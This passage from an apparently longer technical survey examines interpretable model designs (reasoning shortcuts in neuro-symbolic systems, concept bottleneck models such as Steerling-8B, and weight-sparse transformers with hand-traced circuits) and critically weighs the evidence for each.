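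Two prompting methods with similar accuracy also differed surprisingly in how many of their correct answers the executor recovered. On a set of varied reasoning puzzles, the model answered 71.5% correctly when asked for an ordinary chain of thought and 70.0% when asked to plan first. The executor recovered 95.8% of the correct answers in the first case but only 45.7% in the second.

The main weakness is that the executor includes a language model, which may fill in gaps in the instructions. On puzzles that another model, GPT-4.1-nano, got wrong, the executor still reached the right answer from that model's instructions 24.6% of the time. Yang suggests that weaker models sometimes write usable steps and then give the wrong answer themselves. The executor may instead have corrected the reasoning or guessed well. At best, the test shows that the instructions are sufficient to reach the answer,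 not that the first model followed them.

A logic engine avoids gaps. Given the two kinship facts and the name of the rule, any correct engine must produce *mother(Ann, Cara)*, and if either fact is missing, it produces nothing.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

In a reasoning shortcut, a system gets right answers from wrongly identified symbols. This can happen when builders train the translation step using only the final answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network can learn to report a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, because the car stops either way. The trace would then record a red light that wasn't there as the reason for stopping. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone adds a rule that lets the car pass a red light in an emergency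 when no pedestrian is present.

Digit addition is the standard way to study the problem. A network identifies the digits in two handwritten images, and a program adds them. During training, the network receives feedback only on the sum. If the images show 3 and 7 and the network reads 8 and 2, the sum is still 10, so training doesn't correct the mistake. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that a network could even read every pair that sums to 10 as 8 and 2.

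A task can have a huge number of these shortcuts. Nine ordered pairs of digits sum to 10, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). A network that reads both pictures together could read each of these pairs as any of the nine and still get the sum right, which allows 9⁹, or about 387 million, possible mappings for this sum alone. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gives the formula for all the sums from 0 to 18, which yields about 5 × 10⁷⁸ mappings that get every sum right. Only one of them also gets every digit right.

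Reading each picture separately with the same network eliminates all these shortcuts, provided the training data includes every combination of digits. The numbers the network assigns to two pictures of a 3 must add up to 6. If the network reads every 3 as the same number, that number has to be 3, because no other number added to itself makes 6. The same argument works for the other nine digits.

With fewer combinations, reading each digit separately may not be enough. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example in which the only digits are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the training data contains only two combinations, 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, which both sum to 3. The network could swap 1 and 2, swap 0 and 3, or exchange one pair with the other. Even if it has to give each digit a different name, eight readings fit the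 data, and seven of them are wrong. Labeling the 1s by hand also identifies the 2s, which leaves only 0 and 3 to tell apart.

Takemura and colleagues provide an algorithm that checks whether the rules and training examples leave only the intended reading. No known method is fast in every case, but builders of a small system can run this check before training. They can't rely on accuracy to detect a shortcut, because a model that uses one still gives the right answers on data like the training set. The most direct remedy is to label the symbols, but Marconato and colleagues note that these labels usually aren't available.

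The kinship system could learn a shortcut too. Given "Ann is Bob's mother. Bob is Carl's father", a translator might read the second sentence as *mother(Bob, Carl)*. Ann would still come out as Carl's grandmother, since the mother of either parent is a grandmother. Training only on questions like this one would not correct the misreading. A direct question, such as how Bob is related to Carl, serves the same purpose as two pictures of a 3, because misreading "father" makes the answer wrong. There are only twelve relation words, so the builders can easily include many direct questions about each.

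## Routing predictions through named concepts

A logic engine needs rules, and for many tasks nobody can write them. A birdwatcher can list the features that separate a robin from a bullfinch but would struggle to say how much each one should count. A concept bottleneck model learns this during training. One part of the model turns the input into a list of named concepts, such as "thin beak", and another part predicts the label from those concepts alone.

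### A bottleneck with three concepts

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced this design for classification in 2020. Their model has the form

*x* → *c* → *y*

where *x* is the input, *c* the concept values and *y* the label. Every training example needs a label and a yes or no for each concept. Training then penalises both wrong concepts and wrong labels. If the step from *c* to *y* is a weighted sum, it is an additive score like those used on tables, with concepts in place of columns.

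In an invented example, a model has to tell robins from male bullfinches, which both have reddish breasts. It gets a picture of a robin whose beak is in shadow:

| Concept | Value | Weight for robin | Weight for bullfinch | Adds to robin | Adds to bullfinch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Thin beak | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Black cap | 0.4 | −2 | 3 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
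| Total | | | | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The model predicts a bullfinch. Someone who looks at the picture can see that the beak is thin and change that concept's value from 0.2 to 1. This adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the robin's score and takes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from the bullfinch's, so the model now predicts a robin by 4.0 to 1.0.

The weights also show that the red breast can't affect the choice, because it counts equally for both species. But the trace begins at the concept values, so it can't explain why the network gave the beak 0.2.

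### Steerling-8B

A few dozen concepts can be enough for a bird classifier, but a language model has to predict every word of any text, and no list of concepts covers all of that. In 2024, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues adapted the bottleneck to models that generate data by adding a second channel of unlabeled concepts, which carries the information the named concepts leave out.

The company Guide Labs has used the same idea in Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order.

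The concept names came from a pipeline called Atlas. Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each one with words and phrases. They grouped about 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, ranging from machine learning as a whole to one technique for training a particular kind of network. A smaller model then learned to assign the concepts and labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

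The labels that Steerling-8B learned from are themselves predictions from a labelling model. A language model rated how well they fitted a sample of passages that the labelling model hadn't trained on, and the average was 2.94 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues counted a rating of 2 as a success, which means the concept is at least minimally present. People rated similar labels about 0.4 points higher than the language model did. The labels also indicate only which concepts are present somewhere in a passage, and a missing label doesn't mean the concept is absent.

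### Splitting a logit exactly

Before Steerling-8B converts the final residual stream at a position into logits, it splits that list of numbers, *h*, into three parts:

*h* = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and a fixed vector, a list of numbers as long as *h*. A channel's part of *h* is the sum of its concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its activation. There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at any position.

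The conversion from *h* to a logit is linear, so the logit splits in the same way. If *w* is the list of weights for a given token, then

logit = Σ *k*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ · *w*) + Σ *u*ⱼ(*U*ⱼ · *w*) + *ε* · *w*

where *k*ᵢ and *K*ᵢ are the activation and vector of a named concept, *u*ⱼ and *U*ⱼ are those of an unnamed one, and *ε* is the remainder. With invented numbers, the logit for the word "penalty" in a match report might look like this:

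| Part | Activation | Effect if fully active | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association football (named) | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Criminal sentencing (named) | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| All unnamed concepts | | | 5.1 |
| Remainder | | | 1.0 |
| Logit | | | 10.0 |

Setting the football concept to zero and leaving the other parts alone lowers the logit by exactly 3.6. The last step of an ordinary language model is linear too, so researchers can also split its logits into exact sums after training, but Guide Labs chose the named concepts before training and trained the model to use them. The guarantee covers only the immediate effect on one logit. Once the model picks a different word, everything it writes afterwards may change, and the table can't be used to predict how.

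The three parts also add up exactly by definition, because the remainder is whatever is left of *h* after subtracting the concepts. They would add up even if every concept had the wrong name. Madsen and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, warning that if the remainder accounted for most of the prediction, the split would still be exact but practically vacuous. They tried removing the remainder from small models, but kept it because performance suffered too much.

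### The five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a stated kind of attribution, if its training procedure satisfies five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | What Steerling-8B does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the attribution take part in computing the output | Concept vectors feed straight into the logits |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone makes it, within a stated tolerance | The logit is a sum, so removing a term changes it by the size of that term |
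| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention | Training hides random tokens and, in a later stage, adds concept vectors |
| Interpretation | Each name and description matches what its variable encodes | Training uses passages labelled with concepts |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the attribution reports the rest | Training penalises a large remainder |

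Nativeness, agreement and validity concern causes, while interpretation and coverage concern meaning. The distinction matters because a model can get the causes right and the meaning wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The attribution would correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but the name would be incomplete.

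Validity mattered a great deal in practice. The developers wanted users to be able to steer the model, which means pushing its output towards or away from a concept by adding that concept's vector to its internal numbers. Steering worked poorly after the main training run. On scales from 0 to 2, steered text scored 1.07 for containing the concept and 0.97 for quality, while text produced by naming and describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Some less common concepts never became active, however strongly the developers pushed.

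The model had not been trained with such interventions. The developers then did a further run that included four short phases training it to respond to injected concepts, and they also changed the data and other settings. The scores rose clearly, to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality, but the combined score only matched what prompting had achieved on the earlier version.

### How much the concepts account for

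The developers measure coverage by comparing the sizes of the three contributions, ignoring plus and minus signs:

coverage = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

Averaged over predictions, coverage was 85.1% after the main run, 87.6% after the further training, and 89.3% for the version that follows instructions, which leaves about 11% unattributed in that last version. This is a good result for a language model, but coverage counts both channels together, so it doesn't measure how much of an answer came from named concepts. In the "penalty" example, coverage is 90%, but named concepts contribute only 39%.

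Ignoring the signs can also make coverage misleadingly high. If the named concepts add 6 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 6 and the remainder adds 1, coverage is 12/13, or 92%, even though the named and unnamed concepts cancel out and the logit comes entirely from the remainder. Builders who report coverage should give the named share separately and include the signs.

### Whether the names are right

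High coverage is of little use if the concepts don't mean what their names suggest. Madsen and colleagues evaluated the names in a two-phase human study. In the first phase, nine people read lists of words that were unusually common in passages tagged with a given concept, without seeing the concept's name. They judged 55% of the lists to form a recognisable concept, 27% to be borderline and 17% to be incoherent.

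In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the same word lists, without knowing who or what had written them:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person in the study | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names did well, although this phase covered only 34 concepts. But the study tested whether the names fit the training passages. The interpretation condition is about the variables inside Steerling-8B, and the study didn't test whether those variables encode what the names describe.

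Two other measurements involve the model. In one, a language model rated how well the names of a sample of concepts matched the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most. The average rating was 3.81 out of 5 for the instruction-following version, which is evidence that the vectors push the output in roughly the right direction. The rating wouldn't detect the hidden information about gender, because a "sports" variable could promote only sports words and still become active more often when a text is about men.

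The other measurement is the concept loss, which compares the model's activations with the Atlas labels on new passages. The loss is 0.002, where 0 would be perfect, but this is weak evidence of how well Steerling-8B detects concepts. The loss is an average over all 33,732 concepts, almost all of which lack a label in any given passage. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage in its own test. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same small probability, regardless of the text, would also score about 0.002.

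A more general objection to this method is that training rewards the model for reproducing labels, whether or not they are correct. If the labelling model confuses irony with anger, Steerling-8B will learn to activate "anger" for ironic passages, which will lower its concept loss. Builders need a check that doesn't depend on the labels. For example, people who haven't seen a concept's label could read new passages in which the concept is highly active and name what the passages share.

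### An outside test

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can correct Steerling-8B's mistakes through its concepts. They gave it 400 short patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a drug interaction or a suicide risk. The model flagged only 51 of the hazards.

On the 200 cases written by a doctor, Basu and colleagues chose 20 concepts per case whose activations had differed most between hazards the model caught and hazards it missed, and replaced those activations with fixed values. They made the same change to random concepts for comparison:

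| Change | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

The difference between hazard concepts and random ones was not statistically significant. Strangely, setting the hazard concepts to zero corrected more missed hazards than raising them to any of the fixed levels tested.

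This result seems to count against the idea that people can fix a model by editing its concepts, but the test has weaknesses. Steerling-8B wrongly flagged 30.5% of the harmless cases and caught only 35.4% of the hazards. A model that can barely tell the two apart has little medical judgement to correct. Basu and colleagues also chose the concepts by their statistics rather than their names, and they replaced activations, whereas Guide Labs' own method adds a concept's vector across several layers. They describe the concept list as medical, but only about 8% of it is.

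The same paper includes a more successful intervention on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. The researchers added a direction computed after training from the model's internal numbers, which corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of 65 correct detections. The models differ too much for a fair comparison, but a built-in concept is not necessarily easier to use than one found after training.

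### What stays untraced

Everything that produces *h* is untraced. Steerling-8B has an ordinary stack of transformer layers below its concepts, and the split begins only after those layers. Madsen and colleagues say their guarantee covers specified attributions, not every neuron or attention head.

For many questions, the reasoning happens in the untraced part. Suppose Steerling-8B is given "Ann is Bob's mother. Bob is Carl's father" and correctly answers that Ann is Carl's grandmother. Its attribution might credit a concept such as "family relationships", which is accurate but would support "aunt" just as well. Most concepts in the library describe what a passage is about, so they can show the topic behind an answer without showing the inference, whereas the kinship system's three-line derivation contains only the inference steps.

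Steerling-8B also attributes its output to training data by finding training passages whose internal representations are similar to those of a passage it has written. Madsen and colleagues say this measures similarity, not influence. The retrieved passages therefore don't show where an answer came from, and the model might have given the same answer if one of them had been removed from its training data.

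Even the similarity is indirect, because another model encoded the stored passages and a small extra network has to convert Steerling-8B's numbers into that model's format before the search. By Madsen and colleagues' own criterion, the scores should reflect how the model itself represents the text. That would hold automatically if Steerling-8B had encoded the passages, but it now depends on how well the extra network converts the numbers.

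### The cost in performance

To test how concepts affect prediction error, Madsen and colleagues trained small diffusion models and small standard next-token models, each with and without a concept module. They trained each type at four compute budgets and fitted curves to show how the error falls as compute grows. They concluded that concepts increase the error by a small amount that stays the same with scale.

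The fitted curves are steeper for the concept models. For next-token models, the best achievable error falls with compute raised to the power −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. The curves are steeper because the smallest concept models start with a handicap that fades as they grow, not because concepts make models learn faster. The list of concepts has a fixed length, so the concept module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

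A curve that levels off at a minimum error predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual error was 2.72, so the prediction was optimistic but fairly accurate for such a large extrapolation.

The base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%. The gap is about 11% of their score, close to the developers' claim that it is within roughly 10%. The instruction-following version was much further behind, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks while five similar models averaged 45.4%, a gap of 26% of their score. Some of the shortfall is surely due to less training, but these comparisons can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. That would require an otherwise identical model without the concepts. All the comparison models are also well behind today's best.

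Madsen and colleagues make the more surprising claim that models become easier to understand as they grow. All four of their measures improved with compute in the small models. The full-size results are less reassuring for one of them, which measures duplication between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better). Steerling-8B scored 1.55 after its further training. This was better than the 2.16 predicted by a curve based on compute alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a curve that treated model size and training data separately, which had fitted the small models better. The score worsened to 2.86 after the model learned to follow instructions.

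### How information leaks into a concept

The main dispute about concept bottlenecks is over leakage. Suppose the builders of the bird classifier had labelled only one concept, "red breast". Its correct value is 1 for both robins and bullfinches, so it can't separate them. But training also rewards correct species predictions. The first part of the network can therefore learn to output 0.98 for robins and 0.92 for bullfinches, and the second part can learn to predict a robin whenever the value is above 0.95.

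Both values round to "yes", so anyone checking the concept would find no mistake. Unlike in a reasoning shortcut, the model has identified the concept correctly. But the decimals encode the beak's shape, while the trace attributes the answer to the breast's colour. Correcting the concept can also cause errors. If someone confirms that a bullfinch has a red breast and sets the value to exactly 1, the model changes its correct answer to "robin".

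A simple way to measure leakage is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 and see how far accuracy falls. In this example, with equal numbers of each species, it would fall from 100% to 50%. Rounding misses information that a model encodes in which concepts it gets wrong. Another test is to predict something the concept's name doesn't cover, such as gender from the "sports" variable. If the variable's value predicts gender better than the true sports labels do, it contains extra information about gender.

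Koh and colleagues address this by training the two parts separately. The second part learns from the true concept labels, so training no longer rewards the first part for encoding extra information in the decimals of its concept predictions. However, the second part then can't use any information that the listed concepts leave out. The bird classifier with one concept would have to guess. Concept Embedding Models, introduced in 2022, represent each concept with several numbers to recover accuracy, but this leaves more room for unnamed information.

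Steerling-8B compromises by phasing out the Atlas labels during training. At first, the developers replaced the model's named concepts with these labels every time, so that learning to predict words couldn't distort the activations. They reduced this to half the time by the end of the main run and to zero by the end of the further training, because no labels are available when people use the model. The model therefore finished training under the condition that Madsen and colleagues themselves identify as a cause of leakage. The developers kept a penalty for departing from the labels, which should limit leakage but doesn't rule it out.

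A penalty on statistical dependence between the named and unnamed channels discourages the unnamed channel from repeating what the named concepts already encode. The penalty detects only linear relationships, and it can't show that a named concept encodes only what its name describes.

### When leakage may be acceptable

In 2026, some researchers argued that leakage isn't always a fault. If the concept list is incomplete, a model may need the extra information to predict well, and some of it may be harmless. The bird classifier partly supports this view. With only one concept, it would be useless without leakage, but leakage lets it identify every bird, which is enough for someone who only wants to know the species.

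The argument is much weaker if the purpose is to trace the model's reasoning. A reader who sees "red breast" and "robin" will wrongly believe that the colour determined the prediction. The trace is no more accurate for the model having needed the extra information. That need shows that the list was missing a concept, "thin beak", which the builders can add.

If developers can't identify the missing concept, they can put the extra information in a separate channel and report how much it contributes. The prediction may be just as good, and the reader can see that something unnamed affected it. Steerling-8B does this in principle with its unnamed concepts and remainder, but none of its developers' four measures directly tests whether its named concepts are free of leakage.

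### Prototypes instead of names

Builders can also train a model without naming the concepts in advance. The Prototype Transformer, a language model introduced in 2026, learns its own prototypes, which are internal reference patterns, during training. This avoids both the need to label billions of passages and the errors a labelling model could introduce. But someone still has to work out what each prototype stands for after training, and may give it a misleading name.

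PRISM, another 2026 design, could reduce that risk. Madsen and colleagues describe it as forming each prediction from a small mixture of prototypes, none of which can have a negative weight, and tying each prototype to a group of similar training examples. A reader can look at those examples and decide whether a prototype's name fits. For a prototype linked to passages about robins, bullfinches and post boxes, "red things" would be a better name than "birds".

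## Networks with very few connections

A concept bottleneck makes one layer of a network readable but leaves the layers below it opaque. Another approach is to remove almost all the connections in every layer. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron takes input from every number in the residual stream at its position, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Tracing a computation back from the output therefore soon involves most of the network. If each neuron had only a few connections, a person could check them one at a time.

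Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks like this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). (The survey of design paradigms discussed earlier is by a different Gao.) OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes them as models that think in "simpler, more traceable steps". That description is fair for a few small tasks, but these networks are still far from fully traceable.

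### Training with almost every weight at zero

The models are small transformers trained to predict Python code written by other language models. After each update, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually reduces the share, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

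A weight at zero can become nonzero again if an update makes it larger than one of the weights that were kept, so the network can still change its connections. The program also zeroes about three quarters of the values that pass between parts of the network.

One component is a dense table with a score for every pair of tokens, which adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. A reader can look up any entry, so the table makes the network only slightly harder to trace, and the rest of the network doesn't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

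### Finding the circuit for one task

Even a sparse network is too large to read as a whole, so Gao and colleagues examined it one task at a time. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some Python code. In one, it chooses between `.add` and `+=` after a variable's name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. In another, it has to put a colon after `while True` and a line break after `return True`.

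For each task, the researchers searched for a circuit, the small part of the network that carries out the behaviour. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The search, called pruning, looks for the smallest set of nodes that can still do the task when every other node is frozen at its average value on the training data. The circuit must reach a loss of 0.15, which typically means giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

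Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model (one with ordinary connections) that predicted code about equally well. This difference holds at any given task loss.

Every circuit is sufficient for its task by design, because the search rejects any that miss the target. But a network may have several routes to an answer, and the search could find one that the network rarely relies on. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested whether the circuits were necessary, by freezing their nodes and leaving the rest of the network running. Performance fell sharply.

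A small circuit can still be hard to understand. The researchers chose three that looked simple and spent about a day working out each one by hand. They spent part of that time removing nodes that the search had kept unnecessarily. They published the models and circuits, and Neuronpedia (2026), a site with tools for inspecting neural networks, offers a viewer, so other people can check the results.

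### Closing a quotation mark

Python accepts single or double quotation marks around a string, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in three steps:

1. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the string is about to end, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron from there.
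3. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

With invented numbers, the calculation for the code `print("hello` might look like this:

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type | Share of attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| `("` | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | 0.96 |

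The total is positive, so the model predicts a double mark. With a single opening mark, the type would be −1 and the total −0.96.

This is very close to a complete trace of a neural network at work, and a person could check it with a calculator. It has two gaps. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections that the two neurons and the head's channels have to the rest of the network, and only some of its nodes keep the same meaning on other kinds of code.

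The explanation also treats the signal that starts the head's search as a constant, which is a good but not exact simplification. Replacing the signal with a constant throughout the training data raised the model's prediction error about 18% as much as switching the signal off did.

### Counting brackets

Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat, or with two if it is a list inside another list. The model estimates the nesting depth from an average, rather than counting the brackets that are still open as a person would. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A second head compares this average with a threshold and makes the model output two closing brackets if the average is higher.

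An average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets. In the following invented example, the threshold is 0.15:

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 2 | 1 |
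| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of failure from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. When they made a nested list very long, the unpruned model closed it with one bracket, and the errors closely followed the size of the depth signal.

These predictions are the best evidence in the paper that anyone has understood a circuit. Many wrong explanations would fit the ordinary test cases, but few would predict these particular mistakes. The long-list prediction is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The dense models may also use an average, as the researchers' explanation would suggest, or long lists may simply be difficult for small models.

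The published explanation also leaves out part of the computation. To simplify the circuit to 7 nodes and 4 edges, the researchers omitted 11 attention channels and 48 neurons in other layers, most of which seemed to repeat or amplify the same signal. They rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide nodes with mixed meanings, but think it was harmless here. A trace of the 7 nodes would show in general how the model counts, but replaying it would not reproduce the model's exact numbers.

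The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. Later, another head uses that name to locate the value and copies it. Gao and colleagues consider this circuit only partly disentangled.

This circuit comes closest of the three to what a kinship question requires, since a model has to find "Bob" in two sentences to connect Ann with Carl. But the circuit only retrieves a stored value. To answer "grandmother", a model would also have to combine two relations into a third, and none of the 20 tasks requires anything similar.

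### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

In a replication published in February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and extracted circuits for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense models on both pronoun tasks. On the question-mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

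The main result largely held up, but he also found that pruning can produce a circuit that does a task differently from the model. He tested this with a nonsense task in which the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Predicting stories doesn't require this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task with "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so a circuit for the nonsense task was harder to find, but a reliable method shouldn't have found any circuit for it.

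Pruning also changed what some parts of the network do. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model. In a circuit for "he" and "she", an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, whereas in the full model it concentrated on the name. The pruned version still worked because the values it copied were close to zero everywhere except at names. Someone reading that circuit would not learn that the full model's head attends mainly to the name.

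The most serious problem was that many circuits generalised differently from the model. A typical prompt for the two-name task is "when Leo was tired, Mia helped", and the correct next word is "him", referring to Leo. The researcher pruned the model using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. On those prompts, a circuit can reach the same answer by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second.

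The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of these prompts, compared with 89% when the genders differed, so it must have been mostly matching the first name. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender, which means they were following the other rule.

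Part of the cause may be the way transformers rescale the residual stream. Removing nodes shrinks its values, so the network scales up what is left, and a few nodes can then have as much effect as many did before. When the researcher kept the scaling at its original values, the circuits became larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so this change alone doesn't solve the problem.

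He concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that his results give little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. He thinks researchers shouldn't judge circuits only by their size and task performance. Instead of always ablating everything outside the circuit, they could ablate random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes.

His results don't apply directly to OpenAI's circuits, because he set ablated nodes to zero and Gao and colleagues used averages. He thinks averages may give more faithful circuits, though with them he would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. The bracket circuit is also better supported than most, since the failure on long lists occurred in the full model. The test of necessity gives weaker support, because it shows that the full model uses certain nodes, but the model may use them differently from the circuit.

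As with an extracted program, builders who want a trace can avoid the problem by running the pruned circuit instead of the network, but they would have to test the circuit separately. For example, a circuit that chooses the opposite gender to the second name would have a perfectly accurate trace but give wrong answers whenever both people had the same gender.

### Explaining one weight at a time

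Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid both pruning and the choice of a task. They take a single weight and ask on which inputs it matters. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions. Each function is a guess about where the weight matters.
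3. Restore the weight only where a function says it matters. This has to undo at least 75% of the damage to the model's predictions. Restoring it only in the other places may undo at most 25%.
4. Repeat the test on new text.

A function also fails if it picks out more than half of all positions, because a function that picked out every position would otherwise pass for any weight. One weight in OpenAI's model, for example, matters at the words `import` and `from`. After the weight was removed, restoring it only at those words undid all the damage, and restoring it elsewhere undid none.

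The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. For the last column, a weight's average score over ten new pieces of text had to pass reliably. The second and third models come from the February replication. Pythia-70m is a small, ordinary language model.

| Model | Same text (%) | New text (%) | Reliably on ten new pieces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
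| Replication, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Replication, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the share of interpretable weights as 12 to 31%, which doesn't match any column of these results. The last column is the safest to use. It shows a large advantage for sparse models. The order of the four models stayed the same when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used other language models to write the functions, although some rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points.

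Even so, about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model have no reliable description. The true share of understandable weights may be higher, because the functions mostly examine one token and its neighbours and can't easily express a condition such as "inside an open string". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the weights at zero are trivially interpretable, so most of the parameters in a sparse model have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, because a network with 99% of its weights at zero would score at least 99% on this measure even if nobody understood the rest.

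The descriptions also explain when a weight matters but not what it contributes. They can still correct an oversimplified label. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model seems to detect numbers, but several of its nine input weights have narrower roles, such as responding to one-, two- or three-digit numbers. A trace that recorded only "number detected" would leave out these distinctions.

### The cost, and cheaper routes

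Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. The main reason is that graphics chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and can't efficiently skip zeros scattered among them. The H100, a widely used chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on full blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else, according to figures cited by Gao and colleagues. They expect improvements but think these networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

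The circuits may also not stay readable in larger models. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits, but the researchers found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. On more complex tasks, the model still spreads a concept over several nodes that also have other functions. Some nodes, like the one for bracket depth, carry information in how strongly they respond, so a full explanation has to cover the strength of the response as well as its presence. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

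They also tried using a sparse model to study a dense one. They trained the two together with small translators, called bridges, that convert each model's internal values into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary, and a trace of the sparse model would still be a post-hoc explanation of the dense one.

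Another possibility is to convert an existing model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a matrix of weights *W* with the product of two sparse matrices:

*W* ≈ *AB*

This creates a row of intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs through *A* and a few outputs through *B*. Researchers can then rank and ablate these units to find a circuit.

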